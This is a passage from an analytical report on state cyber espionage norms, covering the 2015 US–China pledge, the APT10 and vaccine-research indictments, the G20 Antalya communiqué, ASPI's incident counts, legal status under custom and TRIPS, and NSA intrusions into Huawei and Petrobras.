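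That list combines purposes that the pledge had separated. The Trade Representative's report nevertheless claimed that China had violated the 2015 agreement, according to Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. That July the State Department still said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek further dialogue about it. The two positions probably differed partly because the Trade Representative was building a case for tariffs, which any harmful theft would support, while the diplomats had reason to preserve the agreement.

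In November 2018 the Trade Representative reported that cyber theft against the United States had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since the March findings. FreightWaves' *USTR* gave as an example a finding by the security company Carbon Black that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply in the third quarter. Like FireEye's figures, this finding depended on one vendor's view. Joyce, who had credited the agreement with real effects, now said that the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds" of it and that their behaviour had worsened over the past year. Alperovitch said he could "confidently say that they're back" and listed law firms, insurers, manufacturers and biotechnology companies among the targets. Joyce's and Alperovitch's statements deserve more weight than those of officials who had always expected China to cheat, because both men had reported the earlier improvement.

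### The APT10 indictment

On 20 December 2018, American prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom they described as members of the hacking group APT10, and this time alleged a link to the state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* says the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau there.

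The indictment describes two campaigns. In the first, from around 2006, the group allegedly broke into more than 45 technology companies and American government agencies and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. From 2014 it targeted managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other businesses and governments. The hackers installed malware disguised as ordinary system files on a provider's computers, then stole administrators' passwords and used them to move into its clients' networks. They encrypted the data they wanted and passed it through other compromised machines before sending it out. Victims were in at least 12 countries and included a bank, a mining company, a biotechnology company and a car parts maker.

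When hackers enter through a service provider, the list of victims is weaker evidence of intent, because it partly reflects which clients the provider has. A single break-in at a provider could also expose many companies, some of which might never have found out. If the allegations are right, hackers linked to a Chinese intelligence service kept up a large campaign against companies from 2014 to 2018, continuing through the signing of the pledge, which complicates the account of a decline followed by a return.

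In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the alleged activity "violates the commitment" China had made in 2015. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Secretary of Homeland Security Kirstjen Nielsen were slightly more careful the same day, saying in their *Joint Statement* (2018) that the United States was "concerned that this activity violates" the commitments. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said that the hacking went against the promises China had made to Britain in 2015 and in the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

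As evidence of commercial intent, Rosenstein pointed out that many of the companies Chinese defendants had recently targeted belonged to the ten industries chosen for promotion in Made in China 2025, an official plan. The match is suggestive, and it is hard to see what a defence ministry would want from a packaging company. But a plan for advanced manufacturing also covers much of what a military intelligence service would want, such as aviation and satellites. Rosenstein described thefts "for the apparent benefit of Chinese industries", but neither his speech nor the published summary of the charges names a Chinese company that received the files. According to the summary, the group gave China's intelligence service access to business information, which does not by itself show that Chinese companies benefited.

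Some of the alleged theft also looks like ordinary spying. The group took data from two NASA centres and personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, including their Social Security numbers and salaries. The same hackers could evidently work on both sides of the American distinction between commercial and national-security espionage. Prosecutors did not have to separate the two, because none of the charges (conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft) requires proof that a company gained. Rosenstein made his claim about the pledge at a press conference, and a jury would not have had to decide it.

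He also said that China figured in more than 90 per cent of the department's economic espionage cases over the previous seven years. That figure depends on where investigators looked as well as on who stole. The department had just announced an initiative on Chinese threats that included more enforcement, so more Chinese cases would have followed even if theft had not increased.

### China's denials

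China's response to hacking accusations had not changed since 2013. When Mandiant published its report that year, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Hong Lei, called accusations based on preliminary results "irresponsible and unprofessional". Three months later, his colleague Hua Chunying dismissed a Pentagon report as groundless. In late 2018, Chinese officials were consistently denying that the state sponsored the theft of intellectual property, according to CyberScoop.

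China denied the APT10 intrusions altogether, so the two governments never argued in public about whether a real case was commercial or national-security espionage. Had China admitted the intrusions, it could have argued that it was collecting for its army or that the files never reached a company, and the United States would have had to answer. The Observer Research Foundation noted in 2016 that denying all hacking also gave Beijing a rhetorical advantage, because Washington openly defended hacking for military and political secrets. In a speech in December 2015, Xi mentioned the theft of trade secrets together with "cyber surveillance" and complained of double standards.

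### Vaccine research as a hard case

In July 2020 the Justice Department announced charges against two more hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. The department's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges that they worked with the ministry's Guangdong department while also hacking for personal profit. Michigan Public (2020) reported that their campaign began as early as 2009 and took secrets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It also targeted dissidents and clergy, who hold no trade secrets but would interest a security service.

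Public attention focused on Covid-19. The indictment accused the two men of having "researched vulnerabilities" in the networks of companies known for work on vaccines, treatments and tests, in a passage quoted by BioCentury's *U.S. accuses Chinese government of cyber espionage against COVID-19 vaccine, drug developers* (2020). The passage did not state whether they had stolen any of this research, so BioCentury's summary, which referred to stealing and attempting to steal, went further than the text it quoted. The China Project's *DOJ sanctions two Chinese hackers, accuses China of harboring ‘cyber criminals’* (2020) noted that the department had put Covid-19 in the headline of its press release and called the announcement "calibrated for maximum political effect".

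If the hackers had succeeded in 2020, a government could have used the vaccine data to protect its population and reopen its economy, which were matters of state. Data on doses and side effects would also have been very valuable to a drug company. The same stolen file could have gone to several recipients, which are treated differently under the pledge.

| What the thieves' sponsor does with the file | Position under the 2015 pledge |
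|---|---|
| A health ministry uses it to decide which foreign vaccine to order | Probably permitted, since it informs the state's own decision |
| A state laboratory uses it to develop a vaccine for the country's own population | Unclear, because the state wants public health but its manufacturer also gains ground on foreign rivals |
| A drug company uses it to sell a vaccine abroad | Forbidden, if the state stole it for that purpose |
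| The hackers sell it to the highest bidder | Outside the pledge, unless the state knowingly supported the theft |

The allegations fit all four rows. The choice of target does not show which row applies, because a health ministry and a drug company would send hackers to the same laboratories. The effect on the victim does not show it either, since the American firm loses its secret in every case. Evidence of who received the stolen files and what they had asked for would help, but the indictment does not allege that the hackers got as far as delivering a file.

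The second row is the most difficult. A government in a pandemic might sincerely want only to vaccinate its citizens and still have to give the data to a manufacturer to get the vaccine made. The manufacturer would still have that knowledge once the emergency ended. A government that foresaw this benefit but did not aim for it could argue that it lacked the "intent" to give its company a competitive advantage that the pledge's wording requires. The victim would reply that anyone who gives a rival the formula must intend the consequences. Neither argument is frivolous, and the pledge's wording does not settle the question.

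The ministry allegedly used the defendants while they were also stealing for themselves. If it protected them in return for their services, it helped make their private thefts possible, even if it never ordered any of them. Neither government has said whether the pledge's phrase "knowingly support" covers such protection.

### Whether the understanding survived

By June 2021 Burke was describing the "erosion" of the understanding and doubted that the norm could last without firm American and Chinese backing. One of his explanations is that Xi may have regarded it as a personal commitment between himself and Obama, which expired when Trump took office in January 2017. Joyce's account fits this explanation because he dated the deterioration to roughly the year before November 2018. The APT10 allegations do not fit it, because they describe a campaign that never stopped. The Trimble theft also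 took place while Obama was president, but it counts against the explanation only if the Chinese state was involved.

The Trump administration did not treat the promise as lapsed. Pompeo and Nielsen quoted its full purpose clause in December 2018, more than three years after the summit. CyberScoop reported that Trump and Xi had agreed at a G20 meeting shortly before that to begin negotiations covering "cyber intrusions and cyber theft". The United States was accusing China of breaking the old commitment while asking for talks on the same subject. China denied the thefts, so it did not need to say whether it still considered itself bound.

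## The G20 sentence and its later life

The G20 adopted a wider version of China's promise before American officials accused China of breaking it. On 16 November 2015, a little over seven weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, the G20 leaders ended a summit in Antalya, Turkey, with a communiqué that applied the rule against commercial espionage to every country. G20 economies account for about 85 per cent of world output, according to the White House's *The 2015 G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015).

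The rule is one sentence in a long document about growth, tax, banks and refugees. It appears in paragraph 26, the last before the conclusion, after remarks on the internet economy and a promise to bridge the digital divide.

### What changed between Washington and Antalya

The G20 (2015) communiqué affirms that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property". It then repeats the English wording of the US–China text on trade secrets and on the intent to give companies or commercial sectors an advantage. Poplin (2015), in *Cyber Sections of the Latest G20 Leaders' Communiqué*, read the paragraph as aimed at commercial espionage, particularly China's, and thought it left room for legitimate intelligence work.

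The two statements differ in their first few words. Obama and Xi had said what "neither country's government will" do. The G20 leaders said what "no country should" do, which also covered the many governments outside the G20. "Should" is also weaker than "will", because it describes proper conduct without quite promising it.

ICT stands for information and communications technology, the United Nations' usual term for what Americans call cyber. The White House summary of the summit changed it back to "cyber-enabled", so the American government evidently saw no difference. The G20 term, read literally, may be slightly broader because it more clearly covers an engineer who copies files to a memory stick for a spy.

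The G20 sentence also drops "knowingly" before "support", but it keeps the requirement of intent to help companies. The omission matters only if the hackers' own intent can meet that requirement, since a government can hardly support a theft with the intent of helping companies if it does not know about the theft. It is unclear from the communiqué whose intent counts. If the hackers' intent is enough, a government that paid freelance hackers and never asked what they stole could no longer plead ignorance.

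The G20 adopted none of the mechanisms in the US–China deal. It set up no ministerial dialogue or hotline, and it did not ask members to answer one another's requests for help. *What G20 can do to advance cyber norms*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed that the leaders had extended the deal to all G20 members and that compliance was the next challenge.

### Who wrote it, and whether it was a promise

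Obama told reporters after the summit that the leaders had committed to norms "drafted by the United States", including one against cyber theft for commercial gain. The Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*, which quoted him, described the text as the culmination of several years of American diplomacy. Secretary of State John Kerry had set out the same principles in a speech in Seoul that May. American drafting would explain why the purpose clause reached Antalya unaltered. It also makes the sentence weaker evidence that twenty governments had reached the same view separately.

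In the communiqué, the G20 leaders "affirm" that no country should steal for its companies, but they "commit" themselves "to the view" that states should follow the UN's norms of responsible behaviour. The White House summary kept this distinction, but Obama called the theft rule a commitment.

*The 2015 G20 Antalya Summit Commitments* (Bracht 2015), prepared for the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, identifies 113 commitments in the summit's documents. Two come from paragraph 26: to bridge the digital divide and to help ensure secure use of ICT. The list omits the theft sentence. It also omits the passage on UN norms, even though that passage contains the word "commit", so the list probably covers what members undertook to do and not statements about how states ought to behave. The list has no legal force, but it shows that a careful reader looking for promises in the communiqué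 could leave out the theft sentence.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

Paragraph 26 also welcomes a report that a UN group of governmental experts had finished that July. Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, told the Washington Examiner that all of Kerry's principles "were embodied" in the experts' text, but the one against commercial theft was not. The report's eleven voluntary norms cover such things as critical infrastructure, emergency response teams and supply chain security, and none forbids stealing secrets for companies. *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025) therefore describes the G20 sentence as supplementing the UN norms.

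Under the nearest UN norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts. This covers commercial espionage only if such espionage is already wrongful under international law, which is disputed. The experts had finished their list two months before China accepted the American distinction, which may be why the theft rule is missing. The timing does not explain why a second UN expert group did not add it as a twelfth norm in 2021, when the group explained the existing eleven in more detail.

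The sentence gained more support outside the UN. In November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron of France issued the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration of nine principles open to companies and civil society as well as states. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* later counted 79 states, 33 public authorities, 374 civil society organisations and 688 companies among its supporters.

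The French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Call* keeps almost all of the G20 wording but changes the verb. Its supporters are to assist one another and cooperate to "prevent" ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property for competitive advantage. A company can sign up to that because it can protect its own files, but it can't carry out a rule about what countries should do. The new verb also shifts attention from a government's own spies to thieves in general. A state that endorsed the principle and then stole for its industries would be acting against it, but the text makes this less clear than the G20 sentence did.

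### The G20 afterwards

The strongest sign that the G20 let the subject drop is that others kept asking the group to return to it. In May 2022, when Indonesia held the presidency, The Jakarta Post's *G20 needs to talk about economic espionage again* (2022) conceded that consensus among the most powerful states might seem "an impossible task". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, sent that year's summit a briefing note, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, which called on the leaders to reaffirm the 2015 agreement and have a working group investigate the problem.

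ASPI's analysts tried again under India's presidency. *Combatting the Threat of Cyber-Enabled IP Theft* (Priyandita, Prakash and Hogeveen, 2023), a paper for the network of think tanks that advises the G20, asked the leaders to reaffirm paragraph 26. It also called for a working group to write guidance on carrying out the paragraph and to measure how much theft was occurring, and suggested raising the matter in the UN's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security.

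Priyandita and Hogeveen report that Indonesia, India and Brazil all kept the subject off the G20's agenda during their successive presidencies from 2022 to 2024. They found that most countries in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America do not treat cyber threats to innovation as a major issue. Malaysia, which recognised a threat to "proprietary knowledge" as early as 2006, was the exception. Governments that see little danger to their own companies have little reason to raise the subject at a summit, particularly when doing so would probably cause a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. The United States, which drafted the sentence, holds the presidency in 2026 and can now propose repeating it.

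### How ASPI counted

ASPI based its appeals on a claim that commercial espionage had grown since Antalya. The main study supporting this claim, ASPI's *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (December 2022), used public records to estimate how much cyber espionage affected companies and universities. The figures come largely from the Council on Foreign Relations' Cyber Operations Tracker, a list of publicly reported incidents.

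ASPI's analysts have described the growth in several ways.

| Text | What grew | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Strategist, on the 2022 study | State-sponsored economic cyber espionage | 2017 to 2022 | Tripled |
| Priyandita and colleagues | State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial gain | 2015 to 2022 | Quadrupled |
| Priyandita and Hogeveen | Cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property | 2015 to 2023 | Quadrupled |
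| The Strategist, in 2025 | Cyber operations against private firms | Since 2015 | Quadrupled |

Operations against private firms do not always involve theft of intellectual property. *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, acknowledges that not all the recorded cases are likely to be economic espionage.

The 2023 paper gives the most detail. It cites more than 300 cases since 2009, including about 40 from 2014 to 2016, 229 from 2016 or later, and more than 100 from 2020 or later. The average therefore rose from roughly 13 cases a year in 2014 to 2016 to between 33 and 38 a year afterwards, depending on whether 2016 is included. That is two and a half to three times the earlier rate, although comparing single years could give a larger figure.

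It is unclear what these cases are, because the paper's text calls them intrusions against private entities, while the heading over the yearly figures refers to state-sponsored cyber operations in general. If the heading is right, few of the cases are relevant. According to the paper, espionage makes up more than 80 per cent of state-sponsored incidents, and 20 to 30 per cent of espionage operations since 2020 targeted firms or universities. Out of a hundred cases, that would leave about twenty, some of which would be ordinary spying.

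Incident records also provide little evidence of purpose. For each reported case, the country profiles on ASPI's website list the victims, their sectors and economies, the hacking group, the alleged state sponsor and the date of the report, but not what the hackers took or which company received it. ASPI's definition of economic cyber espionage includes providing the stolen property to domestic firms, so its count cannot establish that a case meets that definition. The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy* asked whether experts could ever be certain that stolen data had gone to competing firms.

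Some of the growth in reported thefts may come from better detection and more willingness to report. ASPI argues that the true number must be higher than reported, because victims hide thefts or find them late. That is very likely true in any given year, but it doesn't show that thefts grew as fast as reports did.

### Which countries were hit

ASPI's regional figures suggest a spread beyond rich countries. Between 2014 and 2020, Southeast Asia's share of the recorded incidents affecting private entities rose from 3.6 to 15.4 per cent, Latin America's from 3.6 to 7.3 per cent, and South Asia's from 6.4 to 7.3 per cent. So few operations were on record around 2014 that a handful of incidents could change these shares substantially, so only the rise in Southeast Asia is large enough to be good evidence of a spread.

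ASPI's texts disagree about who now suffers most. The 2023 articles say that advanced economies remain the largest targets. The Strategist's *Economic cyber-espionage* (2025) says that advanced economies accounted for 60 per cent of reported cases in 2014, but that by 2020 the proportion had reversed and emerging economies bore most campaigns. The 2025 report's figure of nearly 60 per cent for 2020 includes the Middle East and three other regions. Those three account for 30 per cent, so the Middle East must account for almost all the rest, and several of its economies are rich.

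Estimates of the damage are no firmer, and they cannot all measure the same thing. The Lowy Institute cites an American commission's figure of $300 billion a year in US losses, and The Strategist gives up to $600 billion for intellectual property theft in the United States. Priyandita and colleagues put the combined direct loss to the American and European economies at $60 billion to $200 billion.

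The claim that the G20 pledge worked at first is also doubtful. The Strategist credits it with a "temporary dip", and Segal wrote in *New Cyber Brief* that Chinese theft had resumed after a three-year hiatus. But FireEye dated the start of the fall in Chinese intrusions to mid-2014, well before either pledge. Priyandita and Hogeveen's 2025 report is also not a disinterested source on the norm, since the US State Department funded the project behind it, though ASPI calls the report an independent assessment.

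### Whether the rule has become law

The G20 has no power to make law and its communiqué is not a treaty, so the theft rule can bind states only through customary international law or another agreement that already covers the conduct.

The argument that the rule has become customary international law starts with the number of governments that have endorsed it. Besides the G20 and the supporters of the Paris Call, Britain made a similar agreement with China in October 2015, and The Strategist's *Australia needs a long-term strategy to combat IP theft* records another between Australia and China in 2017. No government claims a right to steal for its companies, and China denies the thefts. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within it tends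 to confirm the rule. A denial is weaker evidence of acceptance than an appeal to an exception, but it is more consistent with the rule than openly claiming to be exempt.

States, however, have been careful to speak of promises. When Rosenstein, Pompeo and Britain's Jeremy Hunt criticised China in December 2018, they referred to China's commitments. A government that believed China had breached international law would have had every reason to say so. The Antalya text uses only "should", and the UN's list of norms omits the rule. If ASPI's figures are even roughly right, practice has moved away from the rule.

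Most governments have also shown no view. Priyandita and Hogeveen found that no emerging economy's government had spoken up about cyber threats to innovation, and that only the United States had been willing to prosecute foreign hackers for stealing intellectual property for commercial purposes. Silence can count as acceptance when a state would be expected to object, but a government has little reason to object if it does not think the subject concerns it.

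American sources have described the norm as contested. Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the two countries differ on the norms of responsible behaviour. The commission's own report, *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), named Chinese espionage "for illegitimate economic advantage" among the main points of contention. That complaint concerns China's conduct more than its stated view of the rule, yet it is hard to call a rule general custom when the United States, its chief sponsor, says that China does not share it. *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes espionage as largely left by law to explicit and implicit norms, and the Antalya sentence fits that description.

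The other route to a binding rule is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. The Strategist says that the norm against ICT-enabled theft "aligns" with WTO members' duty to provide minimum standards of protection, and Priyandita and colleagues suggest using the bodies that enforce the agreement. The relevant provision, Article 39, requires members to give people and companies a way to prevent others from acquiring their trade secrets without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices".

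Supporters of this route can argue that a state which must protect foreigners' trade secrets cannot consistently send its own officers to steal them. The obligation would come from a treaty with a system for settling disputes, and no one would have to prove an intent to help companies. But the article obliges a member to provide remedies in its own legal system, and it does not clearly cover what a member's spies do to a computer in another country, where the victim's own government is supposed to provide the protection. "Honest commercial practices" is also an odd standard for an intelligence service. And TRIPS has an exception for essential security interests, though only in listed circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations.

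China and the United States also care about different parts of the agreement. Priyandita and Hogeveen write that China has concentrated on meeting WTO standards in areas such as copyrights, trademarks and patents, while the United States has worried increasingly about trade secrets. Even so, when the U.S. Trade Representative accused China in 2018 of hacking American companies, it did so under Section 301, an American statute.

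The rule's legal status would matter most to a victim state that wanted to retaliate. International law allows a state to answer a wrongful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Without a wrongful act, the state may take only steps that are already lawful. Sanctions on foreign companies and prosecutions of foreign hackers usually are, and the United States has kept to those measures. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Congress passed in 2022, lets the president sanction those who sponsor or benefit from the theft of trade secrets. A company sanctioned under that law can lose its access to American business whether or not the Antalya sentence is binding.

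## American intrusions into Huawei and Petrobras, and the US rule

While the United States was asking China, and then the G20, to renounce commercial espionage, American agencies were also entering foreign companies' networks. The best-documented case is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment. Documents that Snowden leaked describe how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, got into the company's servers and copied some of its most valuable secrets. The American government would not discuss the operation, but maintained that its intelligence work served national security and did not help American companies compete. The operation is therefore the closest known precedent for a state entering a private technology firm and calling the intrusion national-security espionage.

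The *New York Times* and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published their accounts on 22 March 2014, two months before American prosecutors charged the five Chinese officers.

### What the NSA took from Huawei

Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) dates the start of the operation, code-named Shotgiant, to early 2009. It describes Huawei as the world's second-largest supplier of network equipment and a major competitor of the American company Cisco. An NSA unit copied internal documents for training engineers and a list of about 1,400 Huawei customers. It also gained access to the company's e-mail archive and could read much of what the staff had written since January 2009, including messages from the chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, and the chairwoman, Sun Yafang.

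The NSA also obtained the source code of some Huawei products, the programmers' instructions from which software is built. Manufacturers guard source code closely because it can show competitors how a product works. According to the *Times*, as summarised by Reuters in the Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant*, the agency also learned about the workings of Huawei's largest routers and switches. Huawei claimed that this equipment connected a third of the world's people. In one document, the NSA complained of having "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

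This material was at least as commercially sensitive as anything the Chinese officers allegedly took from American companies. Source code reveals more about a company's main products than Westinghouse's pipe specifications or SolarWorld's cost figures would have.

### What the NSA was looking for

According to a 2010 document, one aim of the operation was to find out whether Huawei had connections with the Chinese military. An analyst hoped that learning the company's "plans and intentions" would reveal those of the Chinese government. The NSA also worried, according to the documents, that Huawei's equipment, installed in many countries, would give China new ways to intercept communications.

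The NSA also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei equipment because many of its targets used it, a reason that had little to do with Huawei's own conduct. The *Times* reported that the agency was interested in Huawei's customers in Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba. The NSA also planned to use the access for offensive cyber operations if the president ordered them. Under this reasoning, a manufacturer with no ties to any government could become a target because intelligence targets bought its products.

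Der Spiegel's documents do not show whether the NSA found evidence that Huawei was helping Chinese intelligence. William Plummer, a Huawei executive in the United States, argued that if the spying had happened, the Americans must now know that the company was independent and should announce it. Techdirt's *Leak Shows NSA Breached Huawei's Internal Servers* similarly concluded that the agency had found no proof as of 2010. Both claims go too far, because the documents record what the agency hoped to learn, and it would have had good reason to keep any evidence of such links out of a widely read presentation.

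The documents mention commercial competition but do not state it as an aim. According to Der Spiegel, the agency noted that Western firms had once dominated the network business and that Chinese companies were trying to make them "less relevant". The passage can be read as a worry about American market share, but it also concerns China's growing influence over technical standards and the flow of information, which would matter to an intelligence agency even if it had no interest in Cisco's sales. According to another document, the American intelligence agencies were poorly organised to deal with a single company that raised economic, military, counterintelligence and telecommunications issues at once.

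### How Washington and Beijing described it

Caitlin Hayden, a government spokeswoman, declined to discuss particular operations. She told Der Spiegel that American intelligence focused on national security needs and that the government did not give what it collected to American companies "to enhance their international competitiveness or increase their bottom line". Officials did acknowledge to Reuters that the agencies might collect data on individual firms when assessing a foreign country's economy or when the government was preparing sanctions.

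An American agency can therefore steal a company's secrets, and the government can use them to help design sanctions that reduce the company's business, without breaking the American rule as officials explained it. The company's competitors might gain a great deal from the sanctions without seeing any of the stolen files.

On 24 March Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Hong Lei called for a clear explanation and said China was "extremely concerned". Reuters' *China demands explanation from U.S. on Huawei spying report* (2014) quotes him complaining of American "eavesdropping, surveillance and stealing of secrets". He did not separate the theft of a company's secrets from spying on officials, although the same leak described operations against former president Hu Jintao and the Chinese trade ministry. This fits the position Xi took in Seattle the following year.

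Xi raised the matter with Obama at a nuclear summit in The Hague. According to Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, Obama replied that the United States did not spy for commercial advantage. "We don't share information with our companies," Rhodes told reporters (Reuters, *China Demands Explanation from U.S. on Huawei Spying Report*, 2014). Taken literally, this assurance was broader than Hayden's, which ruled out only sharing meant to make companies more competitive.

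### Petrobras

The Americans had already used this defence six months earlier over Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster TV Globo reported that documents from Snowden named the company as an NSA target. The case resembles the Chinese thefts from steelmakers more than the Huawei case does, because an oil company makes no equipment that carries other people's communications, so an agency could not justify entering Petrobras as a way of reaching Iranian telephone calls.

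Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, replied that the United States collected economic and financial information, for example to get early warning of financial crises, but did not steal foreign companies' trade secrets for American companies. His defense covered much more than spying on military threats. Information about an oil company's condition can help a government forecast energy prices or the Brazilian economy, but it is also useful to the oil companies that bid against Petrobras. The published documents described what the agency took from Huawei and why, but gave no comparable account for Petrobras. The Petrobras case is therefore better evidence of how broadly Washington interpreted a legitimate purpose for spying than of what it did with a company's secrets.

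### The directive and the order

In January 2014, four months after Clapper's reply, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which made the American distinction a published rule. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014) permits the collection of foreign trade secrets and private commercial information only to protect American national security or that of "partners and allies". The directive rules out collecting them to give a competitive advantage to "U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially".

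The Huawei operation began about five years before the directive, so officials could not have been following its text when they started. They presented the rule as what the United States had always done.

A footnote excludes "certain economic purposes" from competitive advantage, "such as identifying trade or sanctions violations or government influence or direction". The words "such as" leave room for other purposes. The example of government influence closely matches the NSA's interest in Huawei's ties to the Chinese military, and the example of sanctions matches what officials told Reuters about watching companies.

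The footnote is narrower than it first appears, because it qualifies only the second sentence. An agency that took trade secrets to prove a trade violation would not be seeking a competitive advantage, but it would still have to show that it was protecting national security. That is easy to argue for a company that sells missile parts to a country under sanctions, but much harder for a steelmaker that receives an unlawful subsidy. If the United States read the steelmaker's accounts and then imposed tariffs, American steelmakers would benefit directly, even as Washington claimed that enforcement was its only purpose.

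A Chinese lawyer could use the same footnote to defend part of the conduct alleged in the 2014 indictment. China could have claimed that the officers who allegedly took SolarWorld's cost and production files were checking whether its trade complaint was honest. That claim would have been weak for the legal advice they also allegedly took, which would mainly have helped SolarWorld's opponents in the litigation. The example shows how easily a government can describe help for its companies as enforcement of trade rules.

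Biden replaced most of the directive on 7 October 2022. The White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) repeats both sentences in almost the same words, but the clause has no footnote. The order's full text, which the blog Station HYPO reproduces, instead lists twelve objectives and permits signals intelligence only to pursue at least one of them. They include countering terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, understanding foreign organisations that threaten national security, and assessing entities that a foreign government controls.

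| Purpose of collecting a foreign company's secrets | Directive of 2014 | Order of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| To help American companies compete | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| To protect the national security of the United States or its allies | Allowed | Allowed, if it serves a listed objective |
| To identify sanctions violations | Not a competitive advantage | Sanctions evasion is a listed objective, if related to another one |
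| To identify trade violations | Not a competitive advantage | Not mentioned |
| To find out whether a government directs the company | Not a competitive advantage | Covered by the objective on entities that a foreign government controls or that act for it |

On paper, then, the order gives agencies less room than the directive did to look for ordinary trade violations. An agency could still justify such spying by arguing that the violation bears on one of the listed objectives. This would not always be difficult, because the list includes "geographic rivalry" among transnational threats.

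Both texts apply only to signals intelligence. Neither covers a spy who persuades an engineer to hand over a design, although Hayden's denial was broad enough to include him. The directive also excluded activities that the agencies undertook to develop their signals intelligence capabilities. If the NSA copied Huawei's source code purely to learn how to exploit its products, it could have argued that the directive did not apply. The order instead lists improving collection capabilities as a legitimate objective when it furthers another of the listed objectives.

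Neither text forbids the United States to steal secrets for a foreign company. Both mention only American companies, much as the Chinese version of the 2015 understanding mentions only a government's own companies. A US agency that took a design to help a British manufacturer would have to justify it as protecting an ally's security, but it would not break the specific ban on spying for competitive advantage.

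### What is in force in 2026

The directive's rule on trade secrets is no longer in force. The *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) revoked everything except sections 3 and 6 and a classified annex. Section 3 requires an annual review of collection priorities, in which officials must weigh the value of the intelligence against the harm of disclosure. The two sentences on companies and the footnote about violations were in section 1, so the memorandum revoked them. A government lawyer justifying spying for sanctions enforcement must now rely on the order.

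The order still appears to be in force, though the evidence is indirect. The European Union allows companies to send personal data to the United States under the Data Privacy Framework, which depends on the order's privacy safeguards. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reported in mid-2026 that the framework remained formally valid while an appeal by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, was pending at the EU's Court of Justice. The framework would probably not have survived unchanged if a president had revoked the order. But the European dispute concerns personal data, so a president could weaken the order's clause on trade secrets without affecting the safeguards that European judges are examining.

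### The four questions applied to Huawei

The stated purpose of the Huawei operation was security, and the evidence for this is unusually good. Outsiders can read what NSA employees wrote for one another without expecting the public to see it, whereas in the Chinese cases they have to infer the purpose. The documents are only a selection and cannot rule out an unwritten commercial motive, but they are better evidence than a spokesman's later denial.

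American officials have inferred commercial motives in Chinese cases from the victims' industries and from how useful the files would be to competitors. The same methods would make the Huawei intrusion look much more like a commercial case, because Huawei competed with Cisco in an industry that American companies had long led. The American government had already blocked some of Huawei's business deals as security risks. An investigator in Beijing with only these facts could have concluded that the NSA was working for Cisco, with about as much justification as the American officials had for their conclusions.

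The NSA took obvious trade secrets, along with executives' e-mails that any intelligence service would want. Press accounts name the White House intelligence coordinator and the FBI as participants in the operation but do not describe any transfer to an American company. That is consistent with the official denials, though a few leaked documents from one agency could not show everything that happened to the files.

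The effect on Huawei's rivals is the most disputed part. Techdirt considered it "clear" that the NSA took the source code partly to stop Huawei from winning more of Cisco's business, but cited no document. It is more plausible that Cisco and others gained indirectly, if the intelligence strengthened the government's suspicions of Huawei and the government then kept the company out of more contracts. The published documents do not connect Shotgiant to any such decision. The leak may also have hurt American companies, a danger Obama's directive had mentioned two months earlier as a "potential loss of international trust in U.S. firms".

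The American position would also have to apply to China. If Chinese military hackers had copied Cisco's source code and customer list to look for ties to the NSA and to find ways into networks that use Cisco equipment, the purpose clause of the 2015 understanding would have put the copying outside its prohibition. Washington could have prosecuted the hackers under US criminal law, but it could not consistently have accused China of breaking its promise.

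### Objections to a rule that the United States applies to itself

Goldsmith, who later doubted the 2015 understanding, saw the Huawei story as proof of American hypocrisy. In *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration* (2014), he called the US insistence that it does not steal for its own companies "self-serving hairsplitting". In another Lawfare piece, he agreed with Peter Singer of Brookings that this argument "is not working".

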